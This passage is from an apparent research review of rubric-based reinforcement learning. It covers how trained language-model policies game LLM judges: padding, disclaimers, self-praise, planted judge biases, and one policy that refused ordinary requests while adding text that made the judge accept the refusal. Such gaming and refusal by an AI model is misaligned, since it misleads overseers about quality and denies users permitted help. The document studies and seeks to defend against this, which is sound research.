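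However, a developer doesn't have to show the policy the rubric. In the usual training setup, the policy receives only the question and the training algorithm receives only the score, so the weights are hidden from the policy whichever design the judge uses. With a holistic verdict, the developer can't see the weights either, and so can't lower the weight of a cue that has become easy to game.

Keeping a rule secret is also weak protection against someone who can test it many times. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions. Björkegren and colleagues cite a news report about a fraudster who spent several months testing a digital lender with 30 SIM cards, worked out its algorithm, and took $30,000 in one day.

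A policy in training gets far more attempts than a person does. Suppose a judge gives one extra point out of ten to answers that end with a warm closing line, and its ratings otherwise vary with a standard deviation of two points. It takes about 64 ratings, half of them for answers with the closing line, before the difference is twice its standard error. Someone who received one rating a week would need more than a year to collect that many, while a policy that writes 16 answers to each prompt needs only four prompts. Even a bonus of a tenth of a point would reach the same threshold after 6,400 ratings, or 400 prompts, and Gunjal and colleagues' medical set has about 20,000 prompts. Training makes higher-scoring answers more likely, so gaming arises even if nobody notices the pattern.

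Training can reward only behaviour that the policy already produces occasionally. It can't reward a warm closing line, for example, if none of the policy's answers ends with one. A policy that could read the judge's instructions might find such ways to raise its score much sooner, so keeping the instructions secret can still delay gaming.

A holistic verdict could also be harder to game because it depends on the whole answer. In the Kenyan experiment, complex behaviours, such as variation in call length, were harder to change than simple ones, such as average call length. A holistic rating may likewise be harder to raise than a mark for mentioning a side effect. But the rating can also depend on tone, length and other features that a specific rubric item ignores, and training could raise the score by changing any of these. Theory alone can't show which effect is larger.

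### When there are only a few attempts

Secrecy is most useful when the scored party has few attempts and learns little from each. This was true of people in the Kenyan experiment who didn't see the formula. They saw only a payment at the end of the week, and Björkegren and colleagues never gave anyone a challenge with a hidden formula for a trait after showing them a formula for that trait. For these people, the standard rule's error was only 3 percent higher than with normal phone use.

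In AI oversight, the closest match is an outside auditor who tests a finished model once, reports only a pass or a fail, and doesn't reuse the questions. A developer who submits 50 versions and keeps the one that passes gets much more information about the test, so secrecy protects it less. Secrecy can also fail on the first attempt if the rule is easy to guess. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the Kenyan paper, cites a study in which a census added a question about owning a flat-screen television. People then underreported ownership by 16 percent in a follow-up survey, apparently to look poorer.

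Unpredictable rules can also discourage gaming, but mainly among people who dislike risk. If a school announces that it will choose by lottery whether to test basic skills or reasoning, a cautious teacher will prepare students for both. In Björkegren and colleagues' model, someone who cares only about the average reward responds to the average weights. Training a policy is closer to this second case, because random differences between scores largely cancel out over thousands of answers. If a judge checks five randomly chosen items from a 20-item rubric each time, the average score is the same as if it had checked all 20 and weighted them equally. Random selection reduces the work of judging, but training still optimizes the policy for the whole rubric.

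Another option is to change the rule whenever people learn to game it. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with three cues and easy manipulation, a case they chose to show how much damage gaming can do. The refitted rule kept switching between heavy and light weight on the most manipulable cue, and it was still doing so after 1,000 rounds. Each version fitted the latest data well, with a squared error below 2, but its error rose above 1,000 once people responded. The robust rule's error was about 7. In simulations based on the Kenyan data, refitting nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds but then got worse.

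Rotating between judges during training has a similar weakness, since the policy can return to an old trick when an old judge comes back. It can also exploit any flaw the judges share at any time. The developer can avoid this by reserving one judge for a final check after training, as long as they don't keep revising the model until it passes.

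## Training against a judge: how scores are gamed

In 2026 several research groups trained policies on one judge's score, then had judges not used in training assess the answers. The training score usually kept rising after the independent assessments had levelled off or started to fall. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not. This can happen because the judge marks rubric items wrongly, which a more accurate judge would correct. It can also happen when the marks are right but the rubric leaves out something important, and a more accurate judge doesn't fix that.

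### A weak judge and a strong judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, in separate runs on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the score was a weighted sum of the judge's marks. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the same rubric items, but its marks were not used in training. On answers the model gave before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83 percent of medical items and 76 percent of science items. The strong judge agreed with it on 92 percent of items in each domain.

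Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified newly credited items, which the training judge marked as met but had not at the previous check. They then calculated the share of these items, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | stayed at 15–21% | stayed at 19–28% |

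Most of the medical policy's apparent gains late in training under the weak judge were not real by the panel's standard. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the policy showed a similar rise of about 25 percentage points.

The rate could rise without any exploitation, because once real improvement slows, items whose marks flip by chance make up more of the new credits. But other measures also got worse. The panel's score for the medical policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.25 to 0.38 about halfway through training and ended at 0.36, while the training judge's score kept climbing. On HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, the same policy rose from 21.4 to 29.3 by step 200 and slipped to 27.7 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 31.9 and ended at 31.6. Training with the weak judge still improved these rubric scores overall, but the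 second half of training lowered them slightly.

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the judges with medical and science experts, who had marked about 3,200 rubric items in each field. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the panel members and the strong judge all scored between 79 and 81, and the weak judge scored 76 in medicine and 75 in science. Since the strong judge agreed with the experts as closely as the panel did, some of the 15 to 21 percent of new credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The comparison also suggests that a gap of four to six points on a fixed set of answers can become a very large difference once a policy trains against the judge.

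Having three frontier models mark every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers looked for a cheaper sign that training should stop. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were for the same policy without the rubric. This gap narrowed as the panel's score rose, and in all four runs it reached its minimum within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. With the rubric in its prompt, the untrained medical policy scored 0.75 with the panel, about twice the best score it reached by training on the weak judge without the rubric.

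### How judges mark items wrongly

The four runs produced 53,447 cases in which the training judge credited an item and the whole panel rejected it. GPT-5.4 explained each error in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations. Three patterns accounted for similar shares of the errors. The table illustrates them with an item from the earlier bicarbonate question, "recommends about 150 mEq over the first four hours".

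| Pattern | Share of errors | An answer the judge might wrongly credit |
|---|---|---|
| The item has several parts and the answer meets only some | 36% | Gives the dose but not the period |
| The judge infers something the answer never states | 35% | Advises "a cautious partial correction" |
| The judge accepts a related idea or the right general topic | 29% | Explains how doctors calculate a bicarbonate dose |

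The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same for both judges, in both fields and throughout training. A stronger judge therefore seems to make the same kinds of errors, but fewer of them. Writing items that each ask for one thing should prevent much of the first pattern, whichever judge a developer uses.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether a judge's credit depends on the content a rubric item requires. In one example, an item requires the policy to ask where a patient lives, but the judge credits an answer that only remarks that guidelines differ between regions. Fan and Yoon took 1,000 answers that had earned credit during training and had GPT-5.5 delete whatever met the credited item. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82 percent of the items, and GPT-5.4-mini credited 70 percent. When GPT-5.5 instead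 deleted only generic statements, the judges kept 93 and 95 percent of the credits, respectively. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, but the judges withdrew credit far less often than they should have.

One wrong mark can reverse the effect of training, because the algorithm compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Suppose four answers score 0.65, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.55, but the judge wrongly gave the first answer 0.15 for an item it doesn't meet. The average is 0.60, so training makes the first answer more likely. With the mark corrected, that answer would score 0.50 against an average of 0.56, and training would make it less likely.

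### When the rubric is incomplete

To study incomplete rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the answers of the medical policy trained on the strong judge with the original model's on 500 prompts. The panel judged each pair with the rubric and again without it, and also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric. It preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when it didn't.

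| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Judge error can't explain most of this reversal, because the same three models gave both sets of verdicts. They found that the trained policy met more of the rubric, but they rated the same answers worse overall. The policies trained on the weak judge lost even more overall quality. The science policy trained on the strong judge came closest to matching its original, yet won only 37.6 percent of the rubric-free comparisons against it.

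Even for the rubric-free verdict, the judges worked from a prompt that defined the five qualities, with instructions to pay special attention to factual errors and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. Judges with those instructions were likely to mark down a policy that had learned to write long lists. A reader who cares less about length might prefer some of the trained policy's answers. The drop in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, but the human experts had checked only the panel's marks on rubric items, not its overall preferences.

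Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the fault lies in what the rubrics reward. Items that give credit for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format, carried 90.2 percent of the weight, while items about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6 percent. A rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer could be misleading or padded. During training, the share of inclusion items that the policy met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 percent, while the share of avoidance items it met fell from 51.6 to 49.6 percent. Safety disclaimers had the largest gain, from 25.6 to 60.4 percent. The average answer grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. This fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's argument that a bonus draws effort away from unmeasured tasks.

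The researchers caution that this evidence is correlational, so it does not prove that the balance of the rubric caused the decline. There was also only one training run for each combination of judge, field and model size. When the policy met more presence items on a given prompt, its answer was usually longer (a correlation of .53) and contained somewhat more false claims (.20). The proportion of claims that were false was unrelated to the presence items (−.01), so the extra false claims seem to come from making more claims overall.

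The researchers ran the same comparison on HealthBench prompts, where the trained policy's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points instead of 1.02. The difference may have more to do with the kinds of questions in the two sets than with their rubrics. The researchers note that HealthBench rubrics are more balanced, with 76 percent of the weight on presence, but that can't explain the smaller fall, because the policy had trained on the other rubrics and the judges giving these ratings saw no rubric.

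### Changing the reward to test the explanation

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, trained the same small model on the same medical collection, but with a different judge supplying the reward. They then had GPT-5.4 compare the trained model's answers with the original model's, using Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free prompt. Coverage in the table is the weighted share of rubric items that the answers met. The original model's answers had 22.6 percent coverage and averaged 2,432 characters.

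| Reward used in training | Wins against original | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 3.1% | 35.7% | 9,195 |
| Weighted sum with more weight on absence items | 8.5% | 36.4% | 9,106 |
| Weighted sum with two general items added | 4.3% | 37.6% | 8,457 |
| Judge's overall preference | 65.4% | 27.5% | 3,584 |
| Coverage combined with precision | 68.0% | 32.5% | 3,533 |

Precision here is the share of sentences in an answer that are factually correct and needed to meet a rubric item. The reward is the harmonic mean of precision P and coverage R, 2PR/(P + R), which stays low if either is low. An answer with 80 percent coverage and 20 percent precision scores 0.32, whereas a plain average would give it 0.50.

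Putting more weight on absence items barely helped, so their small weight can't be the whole explanation. The listed absence items probably didn't describe most of the faults the policy developed. The two general items did, since one required every part of the answer to be necessary and the other required every claim to be correct, but they also made almost no difference. When a judge checked the same two qualities sentence by sentence and the harmonic mean combined the result with coverage, even a simple version won 44 percent of comparisons. Two yes-or-no items are a small part of a long rubric, and in a sum, high scores on the other items can make up for failing these two. The formula therefore seems to contribute to the failure too, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) report.

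Part of the improvement is due to how the test was designed. The rubric-free prompt emphasised accuracy and brevity, which the precision measure rewards directly. The overall-preference reward compared each answer with one from the original model, which was also the opponent in the final test. Ryu and colleagues retested the two successful rewards, but not the weighted sums, with another group's prompt. Both rewards did even better (81 and 85 percent).

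### Planting a known bias in the judge

With an ordinary judge, nobody knows exactly which biases a policy could exploit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, solved this by adding a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, calculates the training score as

training score = rubric score + 0.5 × bonus

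The bonus is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature in the answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers tried four features: certain words, a well-wishing tone, a particular format, and praise of the answer within the answer. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one for health questions. They recorded the rubric score separately, so they could see when the policy began to gain the bonus at the expense of the rubric score.

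Six of the eight policies did so. The exceptions were tone on the instruction prompts and format on the health prompts, perhaps because the policy rarely produced those features there. The table's last column gives the policy's score on a separate test of the same skill. Before training, that score was 31.7 for instructions and 42.8 for health.

| Prompts | Bonus for | Gaming began at step | Early odds ratio | Test score after training |
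|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | nothing | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | certain words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| Health | nothing | – | – | 47.4 |
| Health | tone | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
| Health | certain words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Health | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio describes the first 60 steps, before any gaming. A ratio above 1 means that answers with the feature were more likely than others to be good. Policies found a bias sooner when the feature tended to appear in good answers, presumably because training was already making those answers more common. Six runs can't establish a general rule, but the order stayed the same with smaller and larger bonuses.

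Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. A developer who tested the judge with a short, 300-step training run would have missed it on both sets of prompts. Some general benchmarks would not have revealed it either. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares answers, the self-praising instruction policy scored 10.5, higher than the policy trained without a bonus (8.5).

Comparing answers across training made gaming easier to find. The researchers gave a language-model agent the prompts, answers and total scores, but not the separate rubric score or the bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones and located the start of gaming in all six runs, with an average error of 20 steps. Monitors that looked at each training step on its own missed three of the six.

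The researchers deliberately added a large bonus of 0.5. CHERRL therefore shows how a judge's bias affects training, but not how common or strong such biases are in ordinary judges.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to make shortcuts less reliable. At each training step they ignored a random 30 or 50 percent of a prompt's rubric items. GPT-4o-mini provided the training scores, judging all answers to the same prompt on the same remaining items so that their scores were still comparable. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, scored the policy's answers to new questions. The table gives Sonnet's scores for Qwen3-8B.

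| Items ignored at each step | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Across three model sizes, dropout raised scores late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. Scores still declined, but more slowly. In science, the ordinary policy's score had fallen 21.5 points from its peak by step 600, compared with 16.4 points for the policy trained with half the items ignored.

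Like the random checks described earlier, dropout doesn't change what the policy optimizes on average. According to Yang and colleagues' analysis, it only adds noise. The noise is greatest for answers whose advantage depends on a single item, so dropout might slow shortcuts more than real improvements, though the researchers offer this only as an intuition. Dropping near-duplicate items together worked better than dropping items independently, as one would expect if a remaining copy can keep rewarding the same shortcut.

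Stopping early would have worked better than dropout. The ordinary science policy peaked at 67.5, ten points higher than either dropout policy averaged late in training. Dropout is most useful to a developer who can't run enough checks with a stronger judge to know when to stop.

Yang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the items on which a policy's answers differed most. This did slightly worse than ordinary training, with a late score of 27.0 in medicine against 28.2. Both of their judges marked rubric items, so the study measures how well policies resist wrong marks but can't detect faults that the rubrics leave out.

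### Gaming an overall score

Policies have gamed holistic scores as well. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained policies on a single rating from 0 to 9. They treated GPT-OSS-120B as the standard of quality and taught smaller judges to reproduce its ratings. Some judges gave a rating immediately and others reasoned in writing first. When the judge didn't reason, most policies eventually earned the maximum rating from it, while their ratings from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it.

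Policies trained on reasoning judges seemed to do much better, because GPT-OSS-120B also rated them highly. Then the researchers read about 100 answers from one of these policies, based on Llama-3.1-8B. It consistently refused ordinary requests and added text that led the judge to treat the refusal as correct. The researchers rewrote GPT-OSS-120B's instructions several times but could not get it to catch this. With a different judge, GPT-4.1, the same policy scored 89.6 percent on Arena-Hard's creative-writing questions, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2.

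A rubric didn't prevent gaming when the judge still weighed the criteria itself. Liu and colleagues gave a non-reasoning judge a rubric for each prompt, and its agreement with GPT-OSS-120B rose from .88 to .90. That was as good as the best reasoning judge's .89, but policies still gamed it in the same way. Agreement on a fixed set of answers is therefore a poor guide to how well a judge will resist gaming in training.

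Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found a milder mismatch between how accurately a judge scores individual items and how useful its scores are for training. When GPT-OSS-20B rated each item from 0 to 10 instead of marking it met or not met, its scores were less accurate in all four settings, as measured against three stronger models. Yet policies trained on the ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, by at most about 3 points, probably because the ratings produced fewer ties.

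Other reports describe cruder gaming. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), policies raised a small judge's score with long replies, repeated affirmation and excessive politeness. Filtering out some of these habits and adding a length-based reward led to new ones. Both the old and new habits worked less well on a stronger judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that gaming doesn't require training. A program that repeatedly revised a model's prompt to raise a judge's scores ended up filling every explanation with terms the judge scored highly. That judge had matched 80 percent of human labels on the 15 code repositories used to tune it, but only 52 percent on the full set of 54.

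A judge can still reward self-praise when it marks each item separately. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), answers that claimed to be correct had an average rubric score of 0.83. When a judge marked them again with instructions not to give credit for such claims alone, the average was 0.42. The second judge also had to quote supporting text for each mark, so some of the drop may come from stricter marking in general.

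### The checking panel was not the training target

Mahmoud and colleagues' rubric-free panel exposed faults that the rubric score had missed, but the policy had been trained to raise the rubric score throughout, and no policy had been trained on the panel's verdict. This unequal comparison is the main limitation of their result as evidence about holistic judgment. A policy trained on the panel's overall verdict might have learned to write short, confident answers that left out necessary facts, and a rubric might then have exposed the problem.

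The two experiments that trained policies on holistic verdicts had conflicting results. In Liu and colleagues' study, policies gamed the overall rating severely over up to 1,200 steps. In Ryu and colleagues' study, the policy trained on a judge's overall preference met more rubric items than the original model and won most of the rubric-free comparisons. That judge compared each answer with a reference answer from the original model and was prompted to assess coverage, necessity and accuracy. The training was also much shorter, at about 300 steps. More training might have revealed a weakness, as it did with self-praise in CHERRL.

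A fair comparison would train one policy on the weighted sum and another on the holistic verdict, with the same judge and the same amount of training. Human experts who had influenced neither score would then evaluate the answers. Another language model wouldn't be enough for this check, because in Liu and colleagues' study two other judges gave high scores to answers that any reader would have rejected.

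## Changing only the formula during training

Two studies each trained one policy on a weighted sum and another on a single holistic score, with the same judge, rubrics and amount of training. The holistic score produced the better policy both times. The judge could read the rubric in each case, so these results apply to implicit aggregation, not to verdicts made without a rubric.

### The first comparison

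Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on their medical prompts, using scores from GPT-4o-mini, and tested it on 1,000 prompts from HealthBench. In the July 2025 version of the paper, the policy trained on rubric-free ratings from 1 to 10 scored 24.9 out of 100 on the test. The score was 29.8 when a formula weighed the rubric criteria (the weighted sum) and 31.9 when the judge weighed them itself (implicit aggregation). Implicit aggregation therefore scored 7.0 points higher than rubric-free ratings and 2.1 points higher than the weighted sum.

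Gunjal and colleagues explain the result by saying that fixed weights can be brittle and are hard to tune. But their other results suggest that the exact weights matter little. In a separate experiment, the score was 38.8 without importance labels in the rubrics and 37.2 with them. Keeping only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9.

A two-point difference is small, and the formula wasn't the only thing that changed. The judge marked items separately for the sum but read them all together for the holistic score. On the other hand, HealthBench's own score is a weighted sum of items, so if it favoured either policy, it should have favoured the one trained on a weighted sum. The larger problem is that such a score can rise while answers get worse in ways that no item covers, as happened with the policies Mahmoud and colleagues trained.

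### Same items, different rewards

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* measured both sides of this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts from RubricHub, a public collection with roughly 30 rubric items per prompt. They ran each kind of training three times, for 300 steps, and had a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, score the answers on two measures.

Coverage is the HealthBench score on the items written for each conversation. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of HealthBench items, which practising clinicians wrote and which were not used in training. These items measure whether the answer makes the right decision for the user. One, for example, requires a referral to emergency care to be clear and not buried in other text.

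| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Conjunctive grouping | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| One holistic score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

The weighted sum, the conjunctive grouping and the holistic score all used identically worded items. For the grouping, a language model sorted each prompt's items into two to five groups, and an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every item in it. The holistic score came from implicit aggregation. The last row shows the researchers' own method, which also rewrites the items.

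Training on the weighted sum raised coverage by more than five points but cut appropriateness by more than half. Much of that drop came early; in a repeat of these runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 in the first 50 steps. Grouping the items recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, and the holistic score recovered slightly more. Both also gave better coverage than the sum. Appropriateness was higher in the worst of the three grouping runs (31.9) than in the best weighted-sum run (28.4). The order was the same for an 8-billion-parameter model, whose appropriateness was 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the sum, about 41 with grouping and 47.6 with the holistic score.

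One test prompt reads, in full, "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters and failed both of the clinicians' items, while the policy trained on the rewritten groups met both in 5,277 characters.

Mahmoud and colleagues had attributed this kind of decline to faults that rubrics leave out. Gaps in the rubric can't explain why three rewards with identical items had such different results, so the way the items are combined must matter too. But even the best of these rewards lowered the model's appropriateness by 17 points, and incomplete rubrics may well explain much of that drop.

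### Length, weights and a penalty for change

The researchers also kept the weighted sum and changed other things.

| Change to weighted-sum training | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| New weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
| KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

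Halving the length limit made answers 42 percent shorter but hardly changed their appropriateness. Length therefore isn't the whole explanation, especially as the grouped rewards did better with longer answers. It could still be part of the explanation, though, because even the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's.

The researchers changed the weights by tripling those of critical items, dropping formatting items and duplicates, and deducting a point for needless tests. This made no difference. In the earlier nine-item example, enough minor items could outweigh an essential one at any fixed weight, and a policy has many chances during training to find such combinations.

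A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy's word probabilities move away from the original model's. A weak penalty reduced coverage without improving appropriateness. A strong one restored most of the appropriateness, but the policy then learned little from the rubrics. The penalty was more useful when combined with the rewritten groups. With both, at a penalty strength of 0.01, the policy scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, so it gained about four points of coverage and lost six of appropriateness.

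Adding one general item to every rubric raised appropriateness under the weighted sum from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as grouping did. The item required the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking. Ryu and colleagues had found that two general items made almost no difference. The weights may explain the contrast, because this item's weight was between a fifth and a half of all the others' combined. The item also covers almost exactly what the clinicians' items test, so the researchers left it out of their method.

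Fine-tuning on example answers avoided the loss. RubricHub includes such answers, each the highest-scoring of six under its rubric, and a model trained to imitate them scored 66.3 on appropriateness, well above the untrained model. Picking the best of six optimizes the score far less than hundreds of rounds of training do, which may be why the rubric did no harm here. The example answers may also have been better than anything the small model could write. However, the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on a medical licensing-style exam, while the policy trained on the rewritten groups lost almost nothing.

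### Why a sum rewards easy items

If a policy meets item i with probability pᵢ, its expected score under a weighted sum is

(w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ) / W

where W is the total weight. A small increase in pᵢ raises the expected score at the rate wᵢ/W. That rate is the same however hard the item is and whatever else the answer gets right. A reminder to drink plenty of fluids may earn as much as the correct decision about going to hospital, and a small model can already produce the reminder. Training therefore tends to bring in the easy items first.

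Conjunctive grouping changes the rate. Suppose item i belongs to a group with total weight V, and the policy meets each item independently of the others. The group earns its credit with a probability equal to the product of its items' probabilities, so the rate for item i becomes

(V / W) × (product of the probabilities of the other items in the group)

An item is worth almost nothing if its group will probably fail anyway, but the last item needed to complete a group is worth the group's full weight.

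In the nine-item example, the essential item and the two important ones can form a core group with a weight of 2.4, and the six optional items can form a second group with a weight of 1.8. Answer A misses the essential item, so it gets no credit for the core group, and its score falls from 0.60 to 1.8/4.2, or 0.43. Answer B meets the core group and none of the optional items, so it stays at 0.57 and now ranks first.

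Suppose a policy meets the essential item 30 percent of the time and each important item 80 percent of the time. The table shows, for each item, how fast the expected score rises with the probability of meeting it.

| Item | Weighted sum | Two groups |
|---|---|---|
| Essential | 0.24 | 0.37 |
| Important | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| Optional, when the policy meets each one 50% of the time | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Optional, when the policy meets each one 90% of the time | 0.07 | 0.25 |

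Grouping makes the essential item more valuable and a few scattered optional items nearly worthless. But once the policy meets most of the optional items, completing the set is worth more than three times as much as under the sum. A high score in one group can also make up for a low score in another. With nine optional items instead of six, the optional group would weigh 2.7, and answer A would lead again by 0.53 to 0.47. The way the items are divided therefore matters as much as the rule that all of them must hold.

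Before training, the researchers tested these incentives by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases. The table shows how many points out of 100 each edit added to the reward.

| Edit | Weighted sum | Conjunctive grouping | Holistic score | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name something on the checklist without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +1.4 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −4.5 | −5.8 |
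| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −1.2 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase the answer | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.0 |

Only the weighted sum gave much credit for adding a name, but all four rewards deducted very little for deleting the most important advice. Under a sum, that advice may be only one of 30 items. Under grouping, the formula above suggests another reason. Many of the untrained model's answers had probably already failed the relevant group, so they had no credit left to lose there.

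### Failure clauses

Even a perfect grouping can't penalise a fault that no item mentions. The researchers therefore end each group's description with a failure clause, a sentence naming a fault that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains.

One training prompt comes from someone with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The method turned the original rubric's 32 items into four groups. To pass the emergency group, an answer must send the person for an urgent in-person examination, and it fails if it presents the situation as non-urgent. The other groups cover possible causes, the tests a doctor would order, and clear communication.

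Each group's weight is the sum of its items' weights, which brings back some of the old problem. The emergency group has a weight of 59 out of 233, while the group on possible causes has 118 because the original rubric covered causes in more detail. An answer that treats the accident as non-urgent but satisfies the other three groups still scores 0.75. A developer who wanted the emergency decision to dominate would have to set the group weights by hand.

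Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness from 36.8 to 34.5. Runs with the clauses ranged from 34.5 to 39.8 and runs without them from 33.6 to 35.8, so the clauses' benefit is uncertain. The removal was also incomplete because it deleted only sentences with certain explicit wording.

### The judge still does some of the weighing

In the grouped designs, the judge read all the items in a group, with an instruction that every one must hold, and returned a single verdict instead of separate marks for a program to combine. This kept the items the same but changed the marks, and the judge could pass a group despite a missing item. Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often make this mistake with items that have several parts.

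Other variants cast doubt on the all-or-nothing rule. Giving each rewritten group partial credit on a four-level scale produced an appropriateness of 36.3, and merging everything into one group produced 36.9, both about the same as the full method. Merging reduced coverage, probably because all eight of the policy's answers then got the same score on about two thirds of the prompts, so it could learn nothing from those prompts.

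None of the more successful rewards scored every item separately and added up the results. Among them, the choice of design made little difference, and a plain holistic rating did as well as the carefully constructed groups. This is evidence against using long item-by-item sums as a training reward, and it gives no reason to prefer a more elaborate formula to a judge that has read the rubric.

### Science, dialogue and writing

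The researchers also trained policies in three other subjects. They compared these policies using a more general version of appropriateness, with four questions that apply to any answer, such as whether it deals with the main request first and leaves out unhelpful material. The table shows the change from the untrained model.

| Subject | Weighted sum | Rewritten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
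| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

In dialogue, as in medicine, grouping the original items or scoring them holistically recovered much of the loss. In science, neither method recovered more than about three points, and only the rewritten groups did better. Science items tend to require work such as deriving an energy threshold, so a policy can't meet them just by mentioning the right term. The policy can still earn credit by adding correct material that nobody requested.

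It is debatable whether that makes a science answer worse. When judges compared whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the policy trained on the sum in 262 of 300 pairs, apparently because its answers were more complete. GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model in about 90 percent of the pairs where its decision was stable. Some tasks call for completeness. On a test of research questions that rewards broad coverage of the literature, the weighted sum scored 62.9 and the rewritten groups 61.1.

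It remains unclear why the trained policies' answers became more appropriate in writing, even though adding material raised the reward there too. The science rubrics had far fewer items than the others, about 7.5 per question, so differences between the rubrics may partly explain the differences between subjects.

### How much depends on the evaluator

No clinician read the trained policies' answers. The researchers did check DeepSeek-V4-Pro against physicians' earlier marks on HealthBench items. Its agreement was .62, compared with .65 for the average physician. They also had two other models apply the clinicians' items to the medical answers.

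| Evaluator | Untrained | Weighted sum | Conjunctive grouping | Holistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 22.4 | 21.6 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 73.9 | 77.8 |

All three evaluators ranked the weighted sum last, so that result is fairly secure. Their estimates of the loss differ. Doubao-lite's scores show almost no harm from training on the holistic score, while the other two evaluators' scores show appropriateness falling by about a third from the untrained model's level. Doubao-lite belongs to the same family as the judge used in training, so the policies may have learned to write answers that it scores highly.

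### Gates and prerequisites

Other researchers keep a separate mark for each item but let some marks depend on others. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest rule of this kind, for questions about images. If an answer fails any essential item, or only partly meets two of them, its whole score becomes zero, however many extras it meets. In the nine-item example, answer A would score 0 and answer B 0.57.

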